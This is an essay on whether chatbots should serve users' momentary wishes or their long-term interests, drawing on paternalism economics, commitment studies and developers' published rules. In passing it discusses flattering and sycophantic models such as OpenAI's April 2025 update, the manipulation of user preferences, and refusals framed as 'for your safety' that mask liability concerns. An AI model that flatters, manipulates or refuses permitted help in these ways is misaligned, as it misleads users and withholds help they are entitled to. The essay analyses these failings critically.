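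A system that follows someone's original preferences can make them miserable. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate being one. An assistant that serves his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules in all, including the three in Bob's table. The other five are:

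| Rule | Whose judgment counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Natural shifts | The person as they would have become without the system | Gives up on helping people to improve on that |
| Constrained real-time | The person at each moment, but the system must leave their development unchanged | Often allows the system to do nothing useful |
| Myopic | The person at each moment, with no planning ahead | Still allows quick manipulation, such as clickbait |
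| Privileged | One version of the person that the developer considers correct | Needs a moral argument for that version |
| ParetoUD | Every version the person could become, all of whom must find the system at least as good as nothing | Often leaves only inaction |

The long-run criterion and Railton's adviser both belong in the "privileged" row. ParetoUD, like Bernheim and Rangel's rule, requires agreement, but it includes selves who may never exist. Both replies to the novelist are better than silence by last week's standards and by tonight's, so ParetoUD would allow either. But if months of flattery could turn her into someone who prefers silence to criticism, ParetoUD would forbid the chatbot to be candid even now, because that possible self would not agree to it.

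Carroll and colleagues also point out that the mathematics doesn't distinguish good influence from bad. The numbers in Bob's table could also describe piano lessons that he dislikes at first and comes to love, and few people would call that manipulation. The examples are deliberately simple, and they assume that the developer knows exactly how each action changes a person, but no developer knows this. Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic, because people often manage to help friends whose wishes change, even without a theory of which self's wishes count.

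### Reflective endorsement and its limits

Kanwal and Tran propose that AI systems should serve people's wellbeing only in ways that meet certain conditions. One of these, reflective endorsement, gives the later self a veto:

dissatisfaction with what happened, judged by the person's preferences at time T ≤ ε

Dissatisfaction is high if the person, looking back from time T, would prefer some readily available change to what happened. The developer chooses ε, the amount of dissatisfaction to tolerate. The condition doesn't require the system to maximise later approval, so it gives less reason to manipulate people than the last row of Bob's table does.

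Kanwal and Tran don't specify how to measure dissatisfaction, which parts of the past the person may imagine changing, or how large ε should be. They also describe people as having layers of preference, from momentary wants to lasting values, but don't say how to combine these layers if they conflict at time T. For example, the novelist might be grateful for the comfort and also disappointed in herself for needing it.

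Whether a reply passes can depend on the choice of T. The comforting reply passes if T is tonight or next month, but it might fail if T is five years away and the book is still unpublished by then. Kanwal and Tran mention that a developer could require endorsement over a period instead of at one date, but the developer would still have to choose the period.

The condition also doesn't exclude manipulation, because Bob the conspiracy theorist endorses everything that happened to him. Kanwal and Tran therefore add other conditions. One is that the system must not be expected to increase factual errors in the beliefs that shape a person's preferences. This would protect Bob from false theories, but it doesn't cover a novelist who comes to care less about improving her work, since that is a change in values.

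Another condition limits how far the system may move a person's preferences from where they would have been under some baseline, such as no intervention or, for an AI tutor, a human teacher. It caps both the gap at any one time and the sum of the gaps over the whole period. A lasting change counts toward the sum again at every step, so if a chatbot permanently changes someone's preferences by 0.1 units, it uses up 1 unit of the allowance in ten steps and 10 units in a hundred. If a novelist learned to welcome criticism, that change would eventually exceed any fixed allowance, just as learning to avoid criticism would. Developers would have to decide which changes to permit, and it is a separate question whether they have the right to decide that for their users.

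A baseline is still useful for judging later feedback. A developer could randomly assign some writers to a comforting chatbot for a month and others to a plainer one, then ask both groups to rate the same comforting reply to a rejected novelist. If only the first group approved, their approval would more likely be due to the month of conversations than to the quality of the reply.

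## Is it paternalistic to train an AI system against its users' immediate wishes?

Whether this training is paternalistic depends mainly on whether the users asked for it. A developer who trains a chatbot to withhold comfort because he thinks comfort is bad for people is acting paternalistically. If the chatbot is instead trained to follow the request a user made last week, the developer is doing what she asked, even if she now wants something else. The charge of paternalism is weaker still if users can see how the chatbot will behave and change it. But a setting that people can change at any moment gives them little protection from present bias.

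### When is candour paternalistic?

In *Paternalism and entrepreneurship*, Sugden traces the idea of paternalism to the relationship between a child and a guardian. In the core cases, someone acts as guardian to an adult who never asked them to. The adult's complaint is "Don't treat me as a child".

By this standard, much of what developers might do to correct on-the-spot feedback isn't paternalistic. A chatbot that warns a user that his brother may not repay a loan leaves him free to lend the money. If it declines to call a user's absent partner "toxic", it protects the partner as well as the user, and John Stuart Mill's objection to paternalism doesn't apply to preventing harm to others. Frank criticism isn't paternalistic toward the novelist who asked for it. The difficult case is a user who asks for comfort now and doesn't get it because the developer has decided she is better off without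 it.

Thaler and Sunstein (2003), in *Libertarian Paternalism*, use "paternalistic" more broadly, for any policy that aims to make people better off by influencing their choices. A chatbot that is candid by default for its users' own good would count, even if anyone could switch the candour off. Thaler and Sunstein defend this kind of steering as long as people remain free to choose otherwise, so they don't mean the word as a criticism.

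### The cafeteria argument

Thaler and Sunstein's best-known example is the director of a company cafeteria who finds that customers take more of whatever comes first in the line. She could put the food that is best for them first, arrange the food at random, or arrange it to make them as fat as possible. The longer article *Libertarian Paternalism Is Not An Oxymoron* (2003) adds a fourth option, which is to give customers what they would choose anyway. This isn't always possible, because what they choose may depend on the order.

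Defaults can have large effects. When one employer began automatically enrolling new staff in a retirement savings plan, initial enrolment rose from 49 to 86 per cent, although anyone could leave. Another scheme, Save More Tomorrow, invited employees to commit part of their future pay rises to savings. At the first company to use it, those who joined raised their savings from 3.5 to 11.6 per cent of pay in a little over two years, and very few dropped out. Like the founder on Sunday, they chose while the cost was still in the future.

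A chatbot developer has to decide whether to give the higher reward to the reply a user prefers while reading or to the one that fits what the user asked for in advance. Training on thumbs-up buttons favors the preference in the moment, so a developer who does this can't claim to be neutral.

This doesn't show that the developer should aim at users' long-term good. An essay in Cato Unbound, an online magazine, objects that calling paternalism inevitable is itself a way of framing the question. It also warns that mild measures make stricter ones look moderate, as bans on smoking in aeroplanes did for bans in bars. Sugden's *Why incoherent preferences do not justify paternalism* (2008) also denies that inconsistent preferences make paternalism unavoidable. A cafeteria director can't avoid influencing her customers, but she could display the food in whatever order sells the most, without asking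 what is good for them.

Colin Camerer and colleagues proposed a stricter test in 2003, which they called asymmetric paternalism. A policy passes if it greatly helps people who make mistakes and does little or no harm to everyone else. Cooling-off periods for large purchases are an example, since a buyer who is sure of the decision loses only a few days. A chatbot that asks "Do you want to sleep on this?" before helping to send an angry resignation letter would probably pass too, but one that refuses to write the letter would not.

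### What a developer can't know

Rizzo and Whitman (2009), in *The Knowledge Problem of New Paternalism*, argue that planners lack the knowledge to make people better off by their own standards. A planner would have to know:

- what people truly prefer
- how strong each bias is
- what people already do to control it
- how their biases interact
- whether outside help would weaken their self-control
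- how much people differ in all these respects

The best correction for present bias depends heavily on the size of the bias. Rizzo and Whitman cite a model of taxes on unhealthy food in which half the population is present-biased. If β for that half is 0.99, the best tax is 5.15 per cent, but if it is 0.90, the best tax is 63.71 per cent. A government that mistook a β of 0.99 for 0.90 would set the tax at about 12 times the best rate.

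A cautious planner can avoid the worst of this by setting a low tax. If the harm from a wrong tax grows with the square of the error, any tax less than twice the right one is better than none, so a tax of 5 per cent would help in both cases. Chatbot developers can't rely on small corrections, because strong optimisation turns a slightly higher score for one reply into a large difference in behaviour. Suppose a comforting reply is worth 3 units now, a stern one is worth 1 now and 1 later, and the user has no present bias. If the developer assumes a β of 0.4 and scales up the later benefit to compensate, the stern reply appears to be worth 1 + 1/0.4 = 3.5, and the chatbot would learn to be stern with a user who rightly preferred comfort.

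Rizzo and Whitman also doubt that people reveal their true preferences when they plan ahead. They cite an experiment by Paul Glimcher and colleagues in which people choosing between rewards in 60 and 61 days were as impatient as people choosing between today and tomorrow, as long as 60 days was the earliest date on offer. If this also holds for chatbots, asking users about a reply they will get next week might not remove their impatience. The result conflicts with Augenblick and Rabin's experiment on dull work, in which people chose less work for the present than for any future day.

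In a study by Joel Waldfogel, people valued things they had bought for themselves 10 to 18 per cent more, per dollar spent, than gifts from friends and relatives. Rizzo and Whitman infer that a distant planner would choose even less well than friends and relatives do. But most of the purchases were things like jumpers and books, which involve no conflict between now and later. People seem to choose less well with pensions. When researchers showed employees the likely retirement income from three unlabelled portfolios, only 20 per cent preferred their own to the one typical of their colleagues. Sunstein and Thaler suggest that people choose well where they have experience and good information. The novelist has much more experience of what comforts her than of what a frank reading of her manuscript would bring.

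Some of Rizzo and Whitman's objections are weaker against a chatbot than against a government, because a chatbot can ask each user about their circumstances, which lawmakers can't do for every citizen. It can ask the novelist, for example, whether she wants the criticism tonight. Rizzo and Whitman also accept that outsiders who know about biases can help people by giving advice. Their argument therefore counts against a developer who builds one estimate of β into the rewards, but not against one who trains a chatbot to ask questions and speak frankly.

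Rizzo and Whitman still think the knowledge problem is unsolved. In *The Unsolved Hayekian Knowledge Problem in Behavioral Economics*, they reject Sunstein's more recent suggestion that behavioural policy can now overcome it.

### The case for serving the moment

Sugden goes further and defends people who serve our impulses. He imagines planning on a Friday to tidy his garden shed on Saturday. On Saturday the sun is out, so he goes to the beach instead, where a café owner has bought extra crab for sandwiches because she expected people to come on impulse. On Friday he would have said that he wouldn't need a sandwich, but on Saturday he is glad of it. The owner predicted what he would want and was ready to sell it to him, without acting as his guardian.

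He makes the same point with a model of a wine market. Each person starts with one unit of money and one of wine, to last two periods. In the first period they want little wine and expect that to continue, but in the second they want a lot. Without traders, the price of wine rises ninefold between the periods, and people drink half a unit in each. Traders who foresee the change buy wine early and sell it back at the same price, so people drink a quarter of a unit in the first period and three-quarters in the second. This matches what they want in each period, though not what they had planned.

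Sugden sees a person as the sum of what they choose at each moment, and he holds that the self at each moment has authority over its own decisions. On this view, a chatbot that praises the founder's plan on Tuesday would resemble the café, while one that held her to the request she made on Sunday would be taking the planner's side against her.

But the comparison with a café is weak in several respects. Sugden's result concerns things people are willing to pay for in a competitive market, while a thumbs-up is free and most users pay a flat fee or nothing. Unlike the crab sandwich, flattery often works by making the user believe something false. Finally, Sugden wants people to have as many opportunities as possible, but a developer who trains only on immediate ratings leaves users who want candour unable to get it.

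*Opportunity and Preference Learning* objects that Sugden's standard assumes people will reject any kind of self-constraint, even when they are unsure what they will want. Many people do constrain themselves, like the student who told a chatbot never to write her essays. *Taking psychology seriously* adds that people need not only opportunities but also the abilities that let them feel in control of their actions. A student who can always get a finished essay may lose the ability to write one, even though no opportunity has been taken away.

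### How training differs from a cafeteria

Unlike cafeteria customers, who can see the desserts at the back, chatbot users can't see the replies that training has made less likely, so they may not realise that anyone has steered them. *Neglected topos in behavioural normative economics* distinguishes the options people have from their control over how they choose. Hidden training could leave the options intact and still reduce that control. This objection applies equally to training on immediate ratings, since few users know that other people's thumbs-up ratings shaped the praise they receive. Developers could answer the objection in both cases by publishing what they reward.

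Training also applies one policy to a very large number of people. Korobkin (2009), in *Libertarian Welfarism*, points out that a uniform rule must harm many people even if it helps many others. Suppose that, of every 100 rejected novelists, 30 would be better off by 1 unit with candour and the other 70 would be better off by 1 unit with comfort. Training the chatbot to be candid with everyone produces a net loss of 40 units. Training it to comfort everyone produces a net gain of 40, but still fails the 30 who would benefit from candour. Unlike a law on airbags, a chatbot can avoid this trade-off by behaving differently with different users.

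The most serious difference is that companies have interests of their own. A cafeteria director who puts fruit first gains little from it, but a chatbot company may profit from longer conversations, more subscriptions or fewer lawsuits, and could describe any of these as serving users' long-term interests. It might call frequent visits "long-term satisfaction", or refuse to discuss medical symptoms "for your safety" when its real worry is liability. Immediate ratings at least come from users. But companies usually have a commercial incentive to please people too much, so a company that makes its chatbot more candid even though people then use it less is less likely to be acting from self-interest.

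### Do people want help against themselves?

The best evidence that some people want to restrict their own future choices comes from a bank in the Philippines. In *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (2006) offered 710 of the bank's current and former clients a savings account that locked their money until they reached a date or a sum they had chosen. The account had no financial advantage over an ordinary one, yet 28 per cent opened one. Women whose survey answers showed more impatience about the present than about the future were more likely to do so. After a year, average savings had grown by 81 percentage points more among people who had received the offer than in the control group.

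The other 72 per cent declined, so the result supports offering a commitment rather than imposing one. It also doesn't show that everyone who accepts a commitment benefits from it. *When Commitment Fails* reports another experiment with low-income savers, in which customers chose their own savings plan and the penalty for missing a payment. The accounts raised savings considerably on average, but 55 per cent of customers defaulted and lost money, possibly because the penalties they chose were too small to change their behaviour.

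Even when people agree to a commitment contract, they may not be seeking help with self-control. Carrera, Royer and colleagues, in *Who Chooses Commitment?*, offered 1,248 people contracts that would penalise them for going to the gym too little. Many accepted, and they exercised more. But about half of those who accepted a contract to go more often also accepted one to go *less* often. It is hard to see how both contracts could solve the same person's self-control problem.

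Whether people accepted a contract also had little to do with how time-inconsistent they were, or thought they were. When Carrera and colleagues made people more aware of their own time inconsistency, demand for the contracts fell, although people with that awareness should want them more. Some participants may have misjudged the contracts or accepted whatever was offered. The researchers estimate that offering the contracts made people worse off overall, and that paying people for each visit would have increased exercise by the same amount more efficiently.

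A chatbot developer should be careful about inferring what users want from their decision to switch on a "candid" mode. It could offer some randomly chosen users a "more encouraging" mode instead. If nearly as many accepted that, the choice would be weak evidence of what people want. Rizzo and Whitman suggest looking at patterns of behaviour instead of single choices. Their example is a worker who often drinks away his wages on the way home. If he starts taking a different route or asks his employer to pay him by bank transfer, he shows that he wants to stop. These steps are better evidence than saying he wants to drink less, because they take some effort. A user who writes a standing instruction, keeps it for months and restores it after each lapse gives similar evidence.

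### How much should be left to the user?

Developers can act on people's longer-term wishes in ways that leave users more or less control.

| Design | Who decides | Can the user get comfort tonight? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting that users can change at any time | User | Yes | Gives way when temptation is strongest |
| Commitment that users choose in advance | User, beforehand | Only after a delay | Can bind someone who misjudged what they would need |
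| Candid advice, then compliance | User, after hearing the advice | Yes | Repeated warnings become tiresome or lose their effect |
| Default fixed in training | Developer | No | Harms everyone it doesn't suit |

The example of the 100 novelists shows how the first two differ. Suppose the chatbot is candid by default, and changing the setting takes 0.05 units of effort. If the 70 who are better off with comfort change it and the other 30 don't, the group gains 30 − 3.5 = 26.5 units compared with comfort for everyone. But if those 30 are as present-biased as the novelist, they will prefer comfort tonight and change the setting too, and the benefit disappears.

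If a change takes effect only the next morning, the 30 get the candour they would have chosen in advance. The 70 still get comfort if they chose it before the rejection came, but those who didn't foresee how much it would hurt have to wait until morning. A short delay is a reasonable compromise for manuscripts, because waiting does little harm. It would be a bad one for a user in serious distress, and no setting should stop a chatbot from responding to that distress.

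In *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being*, Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) propose that every provider offer at least one opt-in mode trained for users' long-term wellbeing. Users would choose whether the chatbot acts as a concierge that does what they ask, a collaborator that thinks with them or a coach that challenges them. The coach would briefly explain its objections in terms of the user's own goals, and the user could overrule it or change the mode.

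The easiest training signals to collect would reward features of a single reply that psychologists link to wellbeing, such as helping someone live with uncertainty. The hardest would compare whole conversations by how much people regretted them later. For example, a user may ask for weeks whether someone who rarely texts back is interested in them. "They're probably just busy" is a fair answer each time, but repeating it can delay an honest assessment, which ratings of individual replies would not reward.

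Anderson and colleagues accept that an opt-in mode doesn't remove all paternalism, because labels and defaults still steer people, and they want outsiders to audit these. They compare a good assistant to a therapist and a mentor, whom people usually choose, but also to a parent who refuses a child's requests for sweets, which is the relationship Sugden objects to. They also want the chatbot to watch for patterns such as repeated requests for reassurance, lost sleep or growing dependence, and to respond by slowing the conversation or suggesting another mode. A user who opted in to coaching has agreed to some of this, but perhaps not to the chatbot tracking their sleep.

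The larger weakness is that naive users, who are unaware of their present bias, have no reason to choose the coach mode. It would therefore be most helpful to people who already know about their bias. The paper proposes the mode but reports no test of it.

### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in August 2025 without giving users the choice to keep it, many protested that they had lost a companion or a creative partner. Within days, OpenAI let paying subscribers use the old model again. In January 2026, it gave about two weeks' notice that it would permanently remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and users protested again. OpenAI said only 0.1 per cent of users still chose the model each day.

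Thaler and Sunstein suggest that when planners can't measure welfare directly, they might choose the arrangement that the fewest people opt out of. The newer models did very well by that test, since only 0.1 per cent of all users chose GPT-4o. But only subscribers could select GPT-4o, so the figure understates its popularity among those who had the option. If one user in 20 paid, it would be 2 per cent of subscribers. The test also favours whichever model is the default, since most people never change it.

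A company that withdraws a product because it is expensive or outdated isn't being paternalistic. The protesters' complaint is stronger to the extent that OpenAI acted to protect them from their own attachment. For Sugden, people willing to pay for a warm chatbot have lost an opportunity unless a competitor offers one. Their protests show how much they wanted the model at the time, but not whether they would want it back after several months without it. Longer notice would have respected them in either case, because it would have given them time to adjust without asking them to agree that the model was bad for them.

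### What developers' own rules say

Both Anthropic and OpenAI have published rules for how their models should treat such conflicts. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, warns that technology can easily serve people's short-term impulses at the expense of their long-term interests. Anthropic wants Claude to be engaging only in the way that a trusted friend is. The constitution treats reliance on Claude as acceptable if users would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, for example, but the case is different if they have said they want to improve.

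Anthropic's constitution for Claude treats paternalism and moralising as disrespectful. If someone wants help with something legal that endangers only themselves, Claude should generally lean towards respecting their choice. Users can ask for blunt feedback and, if there are no signs of risk, tell Claude to stop suggesting professional help.

OpenAI's Model Spec tells its models to briefly point out when a conversation seems to conflict with the user's broader, long-term goals, then respect the user's decision. It also tells them not to flatter users, encourage isolation or pursue revenue for OpenAI as a goal.

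Both documents therefore come closest to the third row of the table, candid advice followed by compliance. They also suggest how Claude could help the novelist. Its rules forbid even white lies, so it shouldn't tell her the book is perfect, but it can sympathise with her tonight and offer to go through the manuscript in the morning. This would give her most of the comfort at once and delay the benefit of candour by only a day. It would fail only if she wanted the false praise itself.

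Written rules don't guarantee that a model will follow them. The Model Spec already had a rule against sycophancy when OpenAI released its flattering update of April 2025. The rules also cover the model's behaviour in a conversation, not how the company measures success. A model that never tries to increase engagement can still become more engaging if the company keeps choosing the version that brings people back most often.

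### Would a legal duty of loyalty help?

Some lawyers would deal with these conflicts of interest by making AI companies fiduciaries. A fiduciary, such as a lawyer or a pension fund trustee, has a legal duty to act with loyalty and care towards the people who rely on them. *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (Benthall and Shekman, 2023) gives two reasons for such duties. Clients are vulnerable because they entrust experts with power over their money or health. They also can't write a contract that covers every decision the expert will make, so the law imposes general duties and lets courts review the expert's conduct afterwards.

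Both reasons apply to chatbots, because users reveal intimate problems to a system they can't inspect, under terms that most of them never read. Benthall and Shekman list duties that other scholars have suggested for AI assistants, including avoiding or disclosing conflicts of interest, asking users for enough input and being open about what the system optimises. The last duty would make training much more visible. The European Union's Data Governance Act already requires certain companies that manage people's data to act in those people's best interests. Benthall and Shekman don't take a position on which AI systems the law should cover.

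A duty of loyalty would forbid a company to make its chatbot flattering to increase sales, but an honest company would still have to decide whether comfort or candour is in the novelist's best interests. Under the proposed design procedure, the developer has to assess users' best interests before it can be loyal to them, so it must still decide which self's judgment counts. Trust law avoids a similar question with the prudent investor rule, which holds trustees to an expert standard of investing instead of each beneficiary's tastes. Experts have no comparable standard for how much comfort a person should have.

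The medical version of the duty is a better model for chatbots. Doctors owe their patients loyalty and care, but they also need informed consent. A doctor may explain why an operation is wise or refuse to recommend a useless one, but can't operate on a competent adult who says no. A fiduciary chatbot could tell the novelist how criticism could help her and remind her that she asked for it, but she would decide whether to hear it tonight.
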